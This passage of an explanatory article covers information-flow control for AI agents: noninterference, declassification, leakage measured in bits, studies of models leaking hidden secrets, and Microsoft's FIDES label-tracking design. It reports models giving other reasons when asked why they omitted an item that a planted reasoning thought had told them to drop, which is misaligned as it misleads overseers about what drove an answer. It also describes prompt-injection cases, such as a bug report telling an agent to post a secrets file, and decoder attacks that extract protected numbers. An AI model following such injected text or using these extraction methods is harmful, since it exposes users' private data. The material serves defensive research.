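"Set to" means that the tester puts the trace there, whatever the model would have written. Deleting the trace is close to Goguen and Meseguer's original test, which removes a group's commands from the history. Swapping it is closer to later work on programs, which changes the value of a secret. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands distinguish these two traditions by whether they hide that a secret event took place or hide what a secret value is.

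Checking whether ordinary traces and answers are statistically independent given the question can't establish that the trace has no effect on the answer. Suppose a model always writes the same trace for the question "What is 17 × 24?", namely "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the sum is 408", and then answers "408". Because the trace never varies, it is independent of the answer given the question and passes the check, yet the model may have taken its answer from the trace. If a tester changes the last number in the trace to 508 and the model answers "508", the tester has shown that it did.

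Independence between the trace and the answer can also fail when the trace has no influence on the answer. Green and colleagues found that most models favour the prompt over the trace as a source of private facts. Across many users, such a model's traces and answers would contain the same private facts, because both draw them from the prompt. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean distinguishes information that two parts of a system share from information that flows from one to the other. The difference is causal, so the tester has to intervene to tell them apart.

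A replacement test on the trace shows only whether the answer depends on the trace. To find out whether the answer reveals a diagnosis that is also in the prompt, a developer has to change the profile and see whether the answer changes.

A trace that passes the replacement test completely cannot improve the model's answers. Passing means that the distribution of answers is the same whatever the trace contains, so their average quality is also the same, however one measures it. A careful trace, a trace about some other question and an empty trace would all lead to equally good answers on average. A trace that passes would also be a poor guide for an overseer trying to find out why the model answered as it did.

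Reasoning traces affect answers in practice. Green and colleagues' models were less useful on average with reasoning switched off, so their answers must have differed with and without it. Full noninterference between reasoning and output is therefore the wrong goal for any agent whose reasoning is useful.

But the trace can influence the answer without the answer revealing all of it. The answer has to reveal the conclusion, but the method can stay private. For example, a model can also work out 17 × 24 as 10 × 24 plus 7 × 24. If a tester swaps one correct method for the other, the answer should still be "408", so a reader who sees only the answer cannot tell which method the model used.

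### Releasing a conclusion on purpose

Declassification is the deliberate, authorised release of some secret information. Sabelfeld and Sands observe that some systems would be useless without it. For example, a statistics office publishes the average of salaries that it keeps secret, and a login page that rejects a guess reveals that the guess is not the password. The difficulty is releasing only the intended information.

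Noninterference needs only a small change to express this. Let c(h) be the conclusion that the agent may release from the secret h. The probabilities now have to match only when the conclusions do:

P(output | x, h) = P(output | x, h′) whenever c(h) = c(h′)

Sabelfeld and Sands illustrate the idea with a system that may reveal whether a secret number is odd or even. Its output may differ between 6 and 7, but not between 6 and 8.

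For the restaurant, c(h) is whether the user needs a vegetarian meal. One user might be vegetarian because of kidney disease and another by conviction. The assistant may tell the restaurant that each needs a vegetarian meal, but the rest of the form must have the same distribution for both users. If the assistant asks for a table near the restrooms more often for the first user, it violates the condition, even though the form never mentions an illness.

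The condition also applies to private reasoning, such as the plan to ask for seven o'clock without a deposit but accept nine o'clock with a deposit. The assistant may reveal its opening request but not its fallback. To test this, a tester can replace the plan with one that has the same opening request but a different fallback. If the wording of the first message changes, perhaps becoming less firm because the assistant has more room to compromise, the message leaks part of the plan.

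Choosing c(h) settles what the system releases, but Sabelfeld and Sands also ask who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. Timing matters in the bargaining plan because the assistant may offer nine o'clock only after the restaurant has refused seven.

Who controls what is released matters at least as much. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may record at most four digits of a credit card number for each purchase. If an attacker can choose the digits, a few purchases will reveal the whole number. Prompt injection can give an attacker the same control over an agent. The agent might be allowed to share one dietary fact for each booking, but if an attacker can choose the fact through text on the restaurant's website, repeated bookings could reveal the user's whole diet. One remedy, which Sabelfeld and Sands call robust declassification, requires that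 an attacker who can influence the system learns no more than one who only watches it.

A careless choice of c(h) can also reveal the whole secret, because a rule that permits releasing c(h) also permits releasing whatever a reader can infer from it. An assistant that may tell the restaurant which specialist recommended this diet is, in effect, allowed to reveal the kidney disease.

### Counting what gets out

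When some leakage is unavoidable, the next best thing is to measure it, usually in bits. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A secret with N equally likely values contains log₂ N bits, so a four-digit code, which has 10,000 possible values, contains about 13.3 bits.

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. One yes-or-no answer can reveal at most 1 bit, so 13 answers can distinguish at most 2¹³ = 8,192 codes, and 14 can distinguish up to 16,384. An attacker who gets 14 unrestricted yes-or-no answers can therefore find any four-digit code by first asking whether it is below 5,000 and then repeatedly halving the remaining range.

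Limiting the number of answers protects little unless someone also controls the questions. A cash machine gives a yes-or-no answer only to the question "Is this the code?" A guess at a four-digit code is right one time in 10,000, so each answer reveals about 0.0015 bits on average. An attacker who makes 14 different guesses has a 0.14% chance of finding the code, but one who can ask any 14 yes-or-no questions can find it every time.

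The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on how much information a channel can carry. If a booking form offers 16 times and eight seating areas, the choice of time can carry up to 4 bits and the choice of area up to 3. Two bookings could carry 14 bits, enough for a four-digit code. A 100-character free-text note using only lower-case letters and spaces could carry up to 475 bits. Replacing the note with a short menu removes most of that capacity, much as Lampson proposed for the bill. An honest agent would reveal far less about the user's secrets than these limits allow.

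The actual leak can be measured as the mutual information between the secret and the output, which is the average reduction in an observer's uncertainty about the secret after seeing the output. Alpay and Alpay use a version that excludes information the agent is allowed to release. When the public input is fixed, mutual information is zero if changing the secret never changes the output's distribution. But it measures only what an observer learns, so it can miss the secret's effect on the output. For the trace that never varies, it is zero even though the model copies its answer from the trace, because an observer who already knows what the model writes for that question learns nothing new.

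A leak can also be small on average but serious for some people. Suppose one guest in ten has kidney disease, and the assistant requests a table near the restrooms for all of those guests and nobody else. On average, a booking reveals less than half a bit about the guest's health, but each request for such a table fully reveals that guest's diagnosis.

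## Secrets that shape the output without being mentioned

Researchers can test noninterference on a language model by changing only the secret and checking whether anyone can detect the change from the output. Two 2026 studies ran this test on models instructed to keep the secret. Most of the models failed, although none openly revealed its secret.

### A secret word in a story

The lighthouse story comes from *Can You Keep a Secret?*, by Ari Holtzman and Peter West. They gave each of seven models one of 15 words, such as "violin", "patience" or "invoice", told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A guesser, by default the same model that wrote the stories, then read two stories written with different secret words and picked the one that matched a given word. If the secret had no effect on the writing, any guesser would be right half the time on average.

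| Writer | Guesser's accuracy when the writer was told not to reveal the word | Accuracy when the writer was told to avoid anything associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

The secret word never appeared in any story, but guessers could sometimes name it without being given options. Opus 4.6 named the exact word behind its own stories within 20 guesses in 14 of 30 trials.

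Scores well below 50% also show a violation of noninterference. A guesser that is reliably wrong has detected a real difference between the stories but misread it, so an attacker who knows this can reverse its answers.

Most of these percentages come from 420 trials, but the trials reuse the same 15 stories per model, so they are far from independent. A score near 50%, such as Gemini's 45%, could easily be luck. The high scores are more reliable. With 15 randomly chosen nouns, the four models that leaked most still scored between 60% and 70%. Other models can also detect the signal. Opus 4.6 matched words to DeepSeek's stories 87% of the time, more often than DeepSeek itself did.

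Telling a model to keep the word secret helps somewhat. Without that instruction, accuracy was between 97% and 100% for four of the five models that Holtzman and West studied most closely. The instruction lowered accuracy by 20 to 27 points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet, but for Opus it was 78% with or without the instruction.

The stricter instruction, to avoid every theme or image associated with the word, mostly reversed the leak. When the secret was "patience", for example, Opus wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives at more than ninety miles an hour. GPT-5.4, which seemed to leak least under the milder instruction, leaked most under this one, since reversing the guesses picks its correct story 91% of the time.

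The stricter instruction did make the exact word much harder to name. Across all seven models, free guessing succeeded in 2 of 210 trials, down from 45. Hiding therefore protects a secret that could be almost anything, but it gives much less protection when an attacker can narrow the secret down to a few possibilities, as with whether a guest has kidney disease.

Sonnet's stories show how avoidance becomes visible. Under the stricter instruction, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but the story whose secret was "lighthouse" took place in a hospital waiting room. Nobody would find the hospital story suspicious on its own, but someone who had read all 15 might.

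### When the word leaks and when it doesn't

Short jokes leaked nothing measurable, with accuracy between 46% and 55%. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, so the joke could not reveal which of those 11 it had been given. Jokes of three or four paragraphs did leak, with accuracy of 70% or more for DeepSeek and Sonnet. Five-paragraph essays were almost as long as the stories, but only Llama's clearly leaked, apparently through its choice of topic.

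Larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while the 70-billion version reached 84%. Leakage in Google's Gemma 3 models rose from 59% at 4 billion parameters to 83–84% at 12 billion and 27 billion. If the small models also judged their own stories, as in the default set-up, some of this rise may be because larger models are better at guessing.

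Holtzman and West also tried a decoy, telling the writer to focus on a different word. This worked almost completely for Llama, where accuracy for the real secret fell to 51% and guessers identified the decoy 71% of the time. The decoy lowered accuracy by 16 to 19 points for Opus and DeepSeek and did little for Sonnet. In 75 free-guessing trials, the guesser named the real secret 12 times and the decoy 9 times, but never both. Holtzman and West take this as a sign that a model writes toward one concept at a time. The evidence is thin, since at those rates one would expect both words in only one or two trials anyway.

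### Guessing a guarded number

A guesser that has never seen the writer's other work is a fairly weak attacker. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who prepares. In their game, a challenger puts a random secret into a model's instructions, and the attacker sends the model harmless requests, reads the answers and guesses the secret. Before the game, the attacker can practise on the same public model with secrets of its own choosing to learn how the answers change with the secret.

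Write P(r | p, s) for the probability that the model gives answer r to prompt p when the secret is s. If all secrets are equally likely, the attacker's best strategy after k answers is to choose the s that makes this product largest:

P(r₁ | p₁, s) × P(r₂ | p₂, s) × … × P(rₖ | pₖ, s)

Under noninterference, the product is the same for every s, so the attacker can only guess at random. If the probabilities differ even slightly, the differences multiply with each answer.

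Fairoze and colleagues played this game with eight commercial models, using secrets of one, two, four and eight digits. They instructed each model not to reveal, hint at or encode the number. The harmless requests included lists of random numbers, recipes and trivia quizzes. For each target, the researchers trained decoders, mostly small language models, to predict the digits from the answers. All eight models refused every direct request for the secret.

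The decoders recovered two-digit secrets every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four-digit secrets, they found the exact number 82% of the time for Opus and 44% for Gemini, where a random guess would succeed once in 10,000 tries. With eight-digit secrets, they got 41% of Gemini's individual digits right, compared with 10% by chance. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano leaked some information about the shortest secrets but nothing measurable about secrets of four digits or more.

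These are best-case figures, from the most successful combination of prompt and decoder for each model and length. The 82% for Opus also depended on choosing each new prompt based on the digits already recovered; fixed prompts reached 44%. The signal is still real, since decoders trained on shuffled secrets did no better than chance.

Practising is also affordable. Usage fees came to about $5,000 for the four-digit attack on Opus and about $7 for two-digit secrets on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model. An attacker pays this once and can then use the decoder against anyone whose assistant runs on that model. In a separate experiment, Fairoze and colleagues actively manipulated a realistic personal agent and extracted complete US social security numbers from it.

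### Avoidance as a signal

Fairoze and colleagues propose suppression as the explanation, meaning that a model that has to protect the number 47 writes 47 less often than it otherwise would.

If a model produced random two-digit numbers, each entry would have a 1% chance of being 47, and the chance of 47 never appearing in 1,000 entries would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If 47 is the only number missing, it is almost certainly the secret. Real models have favourite numbers, which can make the attack easier. If a model includes 47 in nearly every list, a single list without it is a strong hint.

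Two results support this explanation. When the researchers put other numbers of the same length into the instructions, the decoder recovered only the protected one and did no better than chance on the rest. Across the eight models, those that avoided the secret more also tended to leak more, though this correlation comes mainly from the gap between the leaky models and the resistant ones.

Opus and GPT-5.4 also leaked more when the instruction to keep the number private was more emphatic. With a one-line request, the decoder got 5% of Opus's digits right, no better than guessing. With a long formal confidentiality policy, it got 64%. GPT-5.4 showed a similar rise, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording. The decoder had trained on only one of the five wordings, so it may have missed some leakage under the casual ones. But that can't explain why it found more leakage under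 the formal policy, which was also new to it, than under the wording it had trained on.

This seems to contradict the story experiment, where telling models to keep the word secret reduced leakage. The results probably differ because of what models do without that instruction. A model told "your word is violin" tends to write about music, so telling it to keep the word secret removes a strong signal. But being given the number 47 may not change the random numbers a model writes, in which case telling it to keep the number secret creates a signal.

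Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, found a similar pattern in ordinary prose. Llama 3.1 8B named a concept in 10% of its texts when the prompt didn't mention it, and in none when the prompt forbade it. But the texts written under the ban drifted slightly towards the forbidden subject. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care. The concept also remained easy to detect in the model's internal activations, perhaps because a model has to keep track of a concept to avoid it. The evidence is correlational, though.

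Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide a stronger measurement in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They gave a model a question with its answer, had it write the reasoning that leads there, and measured how much knowing the answer reduced the model's uncertainty about each next word. A forceful instruction to conceal the answer cut the overlap in wording by about 3% but raised this dependence on the answer by about 11%. Having the model first write a neutral outline, with steps such as "calculate the ratio", cut both by more than a quarter. As with the decoys, giving the model something else to follow worked better than telling it what to avoid.

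Suppression does not explain everything, because the secret evidently also affects aspects of the text that have no obvious connection to numbers. In another test, Fairoze and colleagues used real users' prompts and one-digit secrets, and deleted every digit from the answers before decoding them. They still recovered the secret 61% of the time for Opus, using a numerical summary of each text's meaning, and 41% of the time for GPT-5.4, using only the length of its responses. Chance was 10%. Even for GPT-5.4 nano, one of the resistant models, they recovered it 26% of the time.

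### Why a text filter misses these leaks

A filter that searches for the secret will find "violin" in a story, and a good judge model may notice the stringed instrument that stands in for it. But the story about the man smashing plates contains no hint of patience, and a list without 47 contains nothing suspicious. A single text, like a single booking form, cannot show a violation of noninterference.

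A filter can even create the leak. If it replaces every 47 with another number, the lists that reach the user never contain 47, and that absence is the pattern a decoder looks for.

Fairoze and colleagues compared the two kinds of reader on personal data. They gave Opus 4.6 random subsets of 15 memories from an invented user's profile and routine tasks such as writing an email. A trained decoder and a judge model that looked for explicit mentions then tried to tell whether a particular memory had been in the context. One email to a performance review committee mentioned that the user had taken four days off to attend court, and both readers detected that memory. Only the decoder detected that the user had read two books about adoption, which the email didn't mention.

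Overall, the decoder flagged 64% of the memories that were present and wrongly flagged 32% of those that were absent, a gap of 32 points. The judge's gap was 6 points. The decoder's advantage was smaller at the judge's false-alarm rate of 2.4%, where it found 14% of the memories and the judge found 8%. The test also covered only one profile, and it measured whether a memory's presence could be detected, not whether its content could be recovered. The results are good evidence that a judge flagging nothing doesn't establish noninterference, but weaker evidence that a stranger could learn much from one email.

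Content filters can also miss traits that pass from one model to another through training text. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a "teacher" model with a trait such as a preference for owls writes only number sequences, and a "student" model trained on them acquires the preference. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026) found the same effect with paraphrases of ordinary prose, even after strict filtering. So far the effect is clearest when teacher and student are the same model, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to one common fine-tuning method. It may therefore be weak evidence of what other readers can detect.

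### From the prompt to the reasoning trace

Both of the main studies put the secret in the prompt. An agent's reasoning trace is also in its context when it writes an answer, and there is reason to think a secret there would leak at least as much. Moving the secret word from the developer's instructions to the user's message, next to the request for a story, raised the guesser's accuracy for all five models that Holtzman and West compared, and to 94% for DeepSeek. A reasoning trace is even closer to the answer than the user's message is.

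The evidence from the number experiments is more mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about eight times as much hidden reasoning as visible text, so some of the secret's influence may have passed through that reasoning. Opus 4.6 wrote no hidden reasoning in those tests but still leaked.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment on the trace itself. The researchers asked three open models 50 questions, such as who the five greatest scientists of the 20th century were. Without interference, an expected item such as Einstein appeared in over 99% of answers. The researchers then planted a thought in the trace, for example that the model should avoid Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. With the planted thought, the expected item appeared in 7% to 44% of answers, depending on the model and the kind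 of thought.

When Hao and colleagues asked why the item was missing, the models usually gave another reason. They admitted to the more reasonable planted thoughts in 14% to 71% of cases, and to thoughts that expressed hatred of humans in 1% to 18%. But whatever reason the model gives, Einstein's absence from a list of great scientists is conspicuous, much like the absence of 47 from a list of numbers.

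This is the replacement test from the discussion of noninterference, and it shows that changing the trace changes the answer. It doesn't show that a trace leaks secrets, because the planted thought specified what to leave out. An experiment on leakage would put different secrets only in the trace, ask for unrelated text and check whether a trained reader could tell from the text which secret the trace contained. No published study seems to have done this. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) give rougher evidence that answers carry information about hidden reasoning. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, they trained a model to reconstruct traces from questions and answers alone, and the wording of the reconstructions overlapped substantially with that of the real traces.

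The attacker in the number game also had advantages that many real attackers would lack. It knew the secret's length and could practise on secrets of the same kind. That is realistic for a PIN or a social security number, and perhaps for a diagnosis from a short list. A bargaining plan has no fixed list of possible values, and Fairoze and colleagues did not test free-text secrets. The instructions also had to single out the protected value, since a general request to be discreet gives the model no particular number to avoid.

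An attacker usually also needs many answers. A restaurant can infer little from one booking form. A company's confidential instructions are more exposed because they are the same in every conversation and any customer can ask for as many answers as they like.

The two studies found leaks in different kinds of task, but the leaky tasks all leave the model many choices of the kind the secret can influence. Secret words leaked through stories, where the model chooses the theme, but not through short jokes. Secret numbers hardly leaked at all through open-ended text. They leaked mostly through rigid lists, such as lists of random numbers, where the model chooses every number. Defences that force a model's reply into a fixed form remove most of those choices.

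Training might remove some of these leaks. For a small, well-defined set of secrets, Fairoze and colleagues suggest teaching the model to write each possible secret equally often, whichever one it is protecting. They see no clear way to extend this to secrets in ordinary language, because nobody can list all the phrases whose frequency would have to stay the same.

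## Tracking labels through an agent's steps

A text filter can catch a leak only if it detects the secret in the output, and the experiments with stories and number lists show that it often can't. Label tracking instead records what the model had read before writing the output, and treats any of it as possibly present, whatever the output looks like.

FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), an agent design that Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, works this way. It is "deterministic" because the model only proposes actions, and ordinary software applies fixed rules to decide whether they go ahead. Costa and colleagues built FIDES mainly to stop prompt injection, and most of their evidence is about that. The same mechanism can also stop an agent from revealing a diagnosis to a restaurant, but this use relies on parts of the design that they did not test.

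### Labels on messages and tool results

Every message in FIDES has a two-part label that lists who may read the message and marks it as trusted or untrusted. A message is untrusted if an outsider may have influenced it. The developer's instructions and the user's request start out trusted and public, unless the developer chooses otherwise.

Tool results take their labels from the data they contain. For an email, the permitted readers might be the sender and the recipients. Different fields of one result can have different labels, so an email's date can be labeled trusted and its body untrusted.

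The model's output is harder to label, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a given sentence. FIDES assumes that all of them did, so it gives each response the join of the labels of everything in the context. Only people who may read every item may read the response, and a single untrusted item makes the response untrusted.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article about bringing these ideas into the company's products, gives an example. Alex asks an agent to deal with some unanswered emails. One from Priya previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send Marco a reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco into her email,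 the overlap would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

The labels prevent an honest mistake here, with no attacker involved, but they do so by blocking every reply to Marco, even one that says only that Alex will get back to him.

### The planning loop

The FIDES loop is the ordinary agent loop with some bookkeeping added. Here is a simplified version:

```
context = [developer's instructions, user's request]
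label   = join of their labels

repeat:
    response = model(context)        # reasoning, then a call or an answer
    response.label = label           # the join over the whole context
    if response is an answer:
        return response              # no policy check here
    if the call breaks a policy:
        result = "call refused"
    else:
        result = run the tool
        result.label = join(response.label, labels of data the tool read)
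        label = join(label, result.label)
    add response and result to context
```

The policy check comes after the model has chosen a call and before the software runs it. In Costa and colleagues' formal description, a failed check ends the run. In their tests, FIDES returned the refusal to the model, which could then try something else.

In this loop the label can only become more restrictive. Stored data also keeps its label, because FIDES labels anything a tool writes with the labels of both the call and the data the tool read. If the assistant saves a note about the kidney disease on Friday, the note will still have its label when the assistant reads it the following week.

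### The two policies

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies:

1. Consequential actions: a call that could do damage, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the call and all its arguments are trusted.
2. Confidentiality: a call may send an argument *a* to a set of recipients *R* only if all of them may already read it, or *R* ⊆ readers(*a*).

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) illustrates the confidentiality policy with an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code. An attacker files a report that ends with an instruction to read `.env`, a file that often holds secret keys, and post its contents as a comment. The model may follow the instruction and read the file. But reading a private file makes the whole context private, and the tool that posts comments accepts only public data, so the comment is blocked even if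 the model never detects the attack.

The confidentiality policy only limits where data can go, so it doesn't by itself stop an attacker from steering the agent. The policy on consequential actions prevents the steering, but it doesn't stop a trusted agent from sending private data to the wrong person.

How a developer combines the two therefore matters a great deal for private reasoning. In Costa and colleagues' tests, an agent could send an email if the recipients were allowed to read the contents or if the agent had read nothing untrusted. The second condition is a form of robust declassification. Costa and colleagues assume that the release is intentional if no outsider could have influenced the agent. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel works the same way.

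That assumption is reasonable for attackers, but a model can also leak private data when nobody is attacking it, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it revealed the user's age. In Costa and colleagues' tests, the restaurant reservation tool had only the policy on consequential actions, so an assistant that had read a trusted medical profile could have copied all of it into the booking form. To protect the diagnosis, a developer has to enforce the confidentiality policy even when everything in the context is trusted.

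### The restaurant booking, blocked

Suppose that the developer has done this for the booking tool. Suppose also that the user has specified Friday at seven, so the assistant doesn't need the calendar. The labels then develop like this:

| Step | New item in the context | Who may read the item | Who may read the whole context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request | User, partner, restaurant | User, partner, restaurant |
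| 2 | The medical profile | User, clinic | User |
| 3 | The model's reasoning and its booking call | User | User |

Before running the booking call, FIDES checks whether the call's recipient, the restaurant, is a permitted reader of each field. The restaurant isn't, so FIDES blocks the call.

The form would fail whatever the model wrote in it, even if it didn't mention food, because the profile and the reasoning about it stay in the context for the rest of the run. A later message asking about parking would fail for the same reason.

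This stops a leak that a text filter would miss. If the assistant asks for a table near the restrooms because of the kidney disease, the request has the same label as the rest of the form, and FIDES refuses it, so the user doesn't get a dinner reservation.

### Keeping the profile out of the context

The remedy is to complete the booking without letting the main model read the profile. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the result's label with the context's label. If adding the result would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still use that name as an argument in a later call, and FIDES fills in the contents, with their original label, just before it runs the tool.

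If the main model needs a fact from the variable, it can query a quarantined model, which reads restricted data but has no tools and returns only an answer in a fixed format. Simon Willison proposed this two-model design in 2023 as the "Dual LLM pattern". In Willison's pattern the main model never receives untrusted data, while FIDES hides a result only when showing it would change the context's label.

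Constrained decoding enforces the fixed form by restricting the quarantined model, as it writes, to text that fits a given template. If the template is "yes or no", the model cannot return a sentence, even if the text it is reading contains instructions to write one.

For the restaurant, the whole procedure might go like this:

1. The assistant requests the medical profile, and FIDES stores it as `#profile`.
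2. The assistant asks the quarantined model whether the person in `#profile` needs a vegetarian meal, and specifies a yes-or-no answer.
3. FIDES stores the answer as `#vegetarian`. Its label records that only the user may read it and that it is a yes or no.
4. The assistant calls the booking tool with the name, the time and `#vegetarian`.
5. The developer's policy for that field allows a yes or no from the profile to go to a restaurant, so the booking goes through.

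The restaurant learns one bit of information. The main model's context still has the label of the user's request, so the assistant can keep messaging the restaurant. The main model's reasoning trace can't include the diagnosis, because the diagnosis was never in the model's context.

Step 5 is a declassification, and it works because FIDES labels can include an output's type as well as who may read it. Costa and colleagues rank types by how much information they can carry, so a yes or no ranks below a choice from a list, which ranks below free text. A policy can then make an exception for private data whose type ranks low enough.

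The assistant avoids a labeling problem in step 4 by passing on the answer without reading it. Under Costa and colleagues' rule for combining labels, public free text joined with a private yes or no becomes private free text. If the assistant read the answer, its whole context would get that label, and the exception for short answers would no longer cover what it wrote next. The developer would then need a more permissive policy.

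Sometimes an agent has to learn something from hidden data before it can decide what to do. In one of Costa and colleagues' test runs, a user wants a hotel room in Paris, but only if the hotel's rating is above 4. FIDES hides the reviews, since anyone can write one. The main model sends three questions to the quarantined model, looks at only one answer, "true", and books the room. Its context now contains one word that depends on untrusted reviews, but Costa and colleagues argue that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an attack.

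### What the yes-or-no answer can still give away

The type in the label shows how much information an answer can carry, but not its subject. "Does she need a vegetarian meal?" and "Does she have kidney disease?" both produce a private yes or no, so a policy that accepts any such answer from the profile accepts both. The developer could set the question in advance. Otherwise, the policy should at least require that the assistant has read nothing untrusted when it asks, so that the restaurant's website can't suggest the question. Limiting the number of questions would also help.

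Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, avoid the problem by leaving declassification out of a successor to FIDES. They argue that whether releasing private data is appropriate depends too much on the situation, so their system asks the user to approve each call that would release it. This would work well enough for the restaurant, where the user sees a form with one vegetarian meal on it and approves it, but less well for someone who has to approve forty such forms a day.

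The quarantined model can also be wrong. Planted text can still influence its answer, although a false "yes" about a vegetarian meal is about the worst outcome here. If the quarantined model reasons before it answers, its trace will probably mention the kidney disease. The software has to discard that trace or store it under the same label as the profile, or the developer will only have moved the private reasoning from one model to another.

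This remedy follows from the FIDES design, but Costa and colleagues' results don't show how well it works. In their tests, FIDES put data in variables only when it was untrusted, never because it was confidential, and they left out constrained decoding because most of the tasks didn't need it. Microsoft mentions hiding confidential data and constrained decoding as directions for future work on its products.

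### What FIDES guarantees

Costa and colleagues prove that their label-tracking loop can enforce explicit secrecy. Write d₁ ~ d₂ if two versions of the stored data differ only in their secrets, and let g be the combined effect of a run's steps on that data. Explicit secrecy requires, for every run, that

g(d₁) ~ g(d₂) whenever d₁ ~ d₂

One could test this by taking the steps the agent chose for one medical profile, replaying them on a different profile and comparing everything public afterwards. A step that copies the profile to a public page would fail, because the page would differ between the two runs.

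Noninterference is stricter than explicit secrecy because the agent would start again with the second profile and could choose different steps. It therefore also covers what an observer learns from the agent's choices. Suppose the restaurant offers two tools that take no arguments, one that opens its vegetarian menu and one that opens its full menu. An assistant reads the profile and opens the vegetarian menu. The confidentiality policy has no argument to check, and replaying that step with another profile would have the same effect, so explicit secrecy holds even though the restaurant can see which menu the assistant opened.

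The order of the calls or the absence of a call can reveal something in the same way. Costa and colleagues accept these leaks because noninterference would block too many tools. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a tracking system for Android phones, also settle for explicit secrecy.

Timing and the size of network messages are outside their model altogether, so covert channels of that kind stay open.

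The proof also treats the language model as deterministic, and the threat model assumes that the tools behave as described. The labels must also be correct, which may be the weakest point in practice. According to Microsoft's current documentation for Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, a tool result without a label counts as untrusted and public by default. The documentation calls this secure by default, which is true for prompt injection but not for secrets. A medical profile that the developer forgot to label would count as public and pass every confidentiality check.

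### Where the reasoning trace sits

Costa and colleagues' formal model doesn't represent reasoning traces separately. The language model returns a tool call or an answer, and the trace is most naturally part of that response. The trace then gets the label of the whole context, and so does anything the language model writes after reading it. Sending the trace back with the next tool result doesn't make the label more restrictive, because everything in the trace came from data already in the context.

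Label tracking works for sensitive data that turns up in the reasoning. The diagnosis keeps the same label whether the model copies it from the profile or from its own trace.

The protection relies on Costa and colleagues' assumption that outsiders don't see the model's inputs or outputs, though. They also treat replies to the user as inconsequential, so the loop returns the final answer without a policy check. This is mostly fine for the restaurant booking, since the user may read anything that comes from her own profile.

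It is not fine if she shares the chat with her partner, who isn't allowed to read the medical profile, or if the product displays the reasoning trace to people who aren't allowed to read everything in it. In Sam and colleagues' password test, the user wasn't allowed to know the password, but even an on-screen summary of the reasoning revealed it. In products like these, the answer and the displayed trace are external channels and need the same check as an email.

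Costa and colleagues anticipate part of this and suggest checking every action, including the final answer and each query to the model. FIDES already returns the answer with its label, so the software could compare the permitted readers with the people who can see the chat. But checking the queries would make the company that runs the model a recipient too, and FIDES could not send the profile even to the quarantined model unless that company was on the profile's list of readers.

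Label tracking does much less to protect reasoning that is confidential even when its sources are not. The assistant's bargaining plan, for example, might draw only on the user's request and the restaurant's terms. The restaurant may read both, so under the rules it may also read the plan. FIDES also treats the developer's confidential instructions as public unless somebody labels them otherwise.

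If a developer labeled the instructions or the trace private, the agent could not contact the restaurant. The instructions are in the context from the start, and the trace is there before the first tool call, so everything the agent did would also have the private label.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging app Slack. They combined each task with every planted instruction for its setting and assumed the attacker knew the agent's tools.

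A basic agent without labels carried out 152 of the planted instructions, while FIDES with policy checks on carried out none. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successful attacks, but Costa and colleagues rejected all three after checking them by hand. They also excluded attacks that only change the wording of an answer, such as one that makes the agent praise a particular destination, because FIDES doesn't try to prevent those.

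Even with the checks off, FIDES carried out only 21 planted instructions, because the variables usually kept the main model from seeing them.

The cost is in ordinary tasks that the agent can no longer finish. These are the completion rates without any attack, averaged over the four settings:

| Agent | With GPT-4o | With o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 84% | 84% |
| FIDES, checks off | 61% | 78% |
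| Basic agent with labels and checks | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES, checks on | 50% | 61% |

With the checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with GPT-4o, and 16 points more with o1. Costa and colleagues report that with the checks off, FIDES did 6.3 points worse than the basic agent with o1 and 23.7 points worse with the weaker GPT-4o. These gaps measure how much the variables confuse the model, not the full effect of security on task completion. With o1, an unprotected agent finished 84% of the tasks and a fully protected one finished 61%, a difference of 23 points.

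Some of those failures happen because the policies work as intended. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to schedule a payment. The labels don't distinguish this from a prompt injection, so the policies block it.

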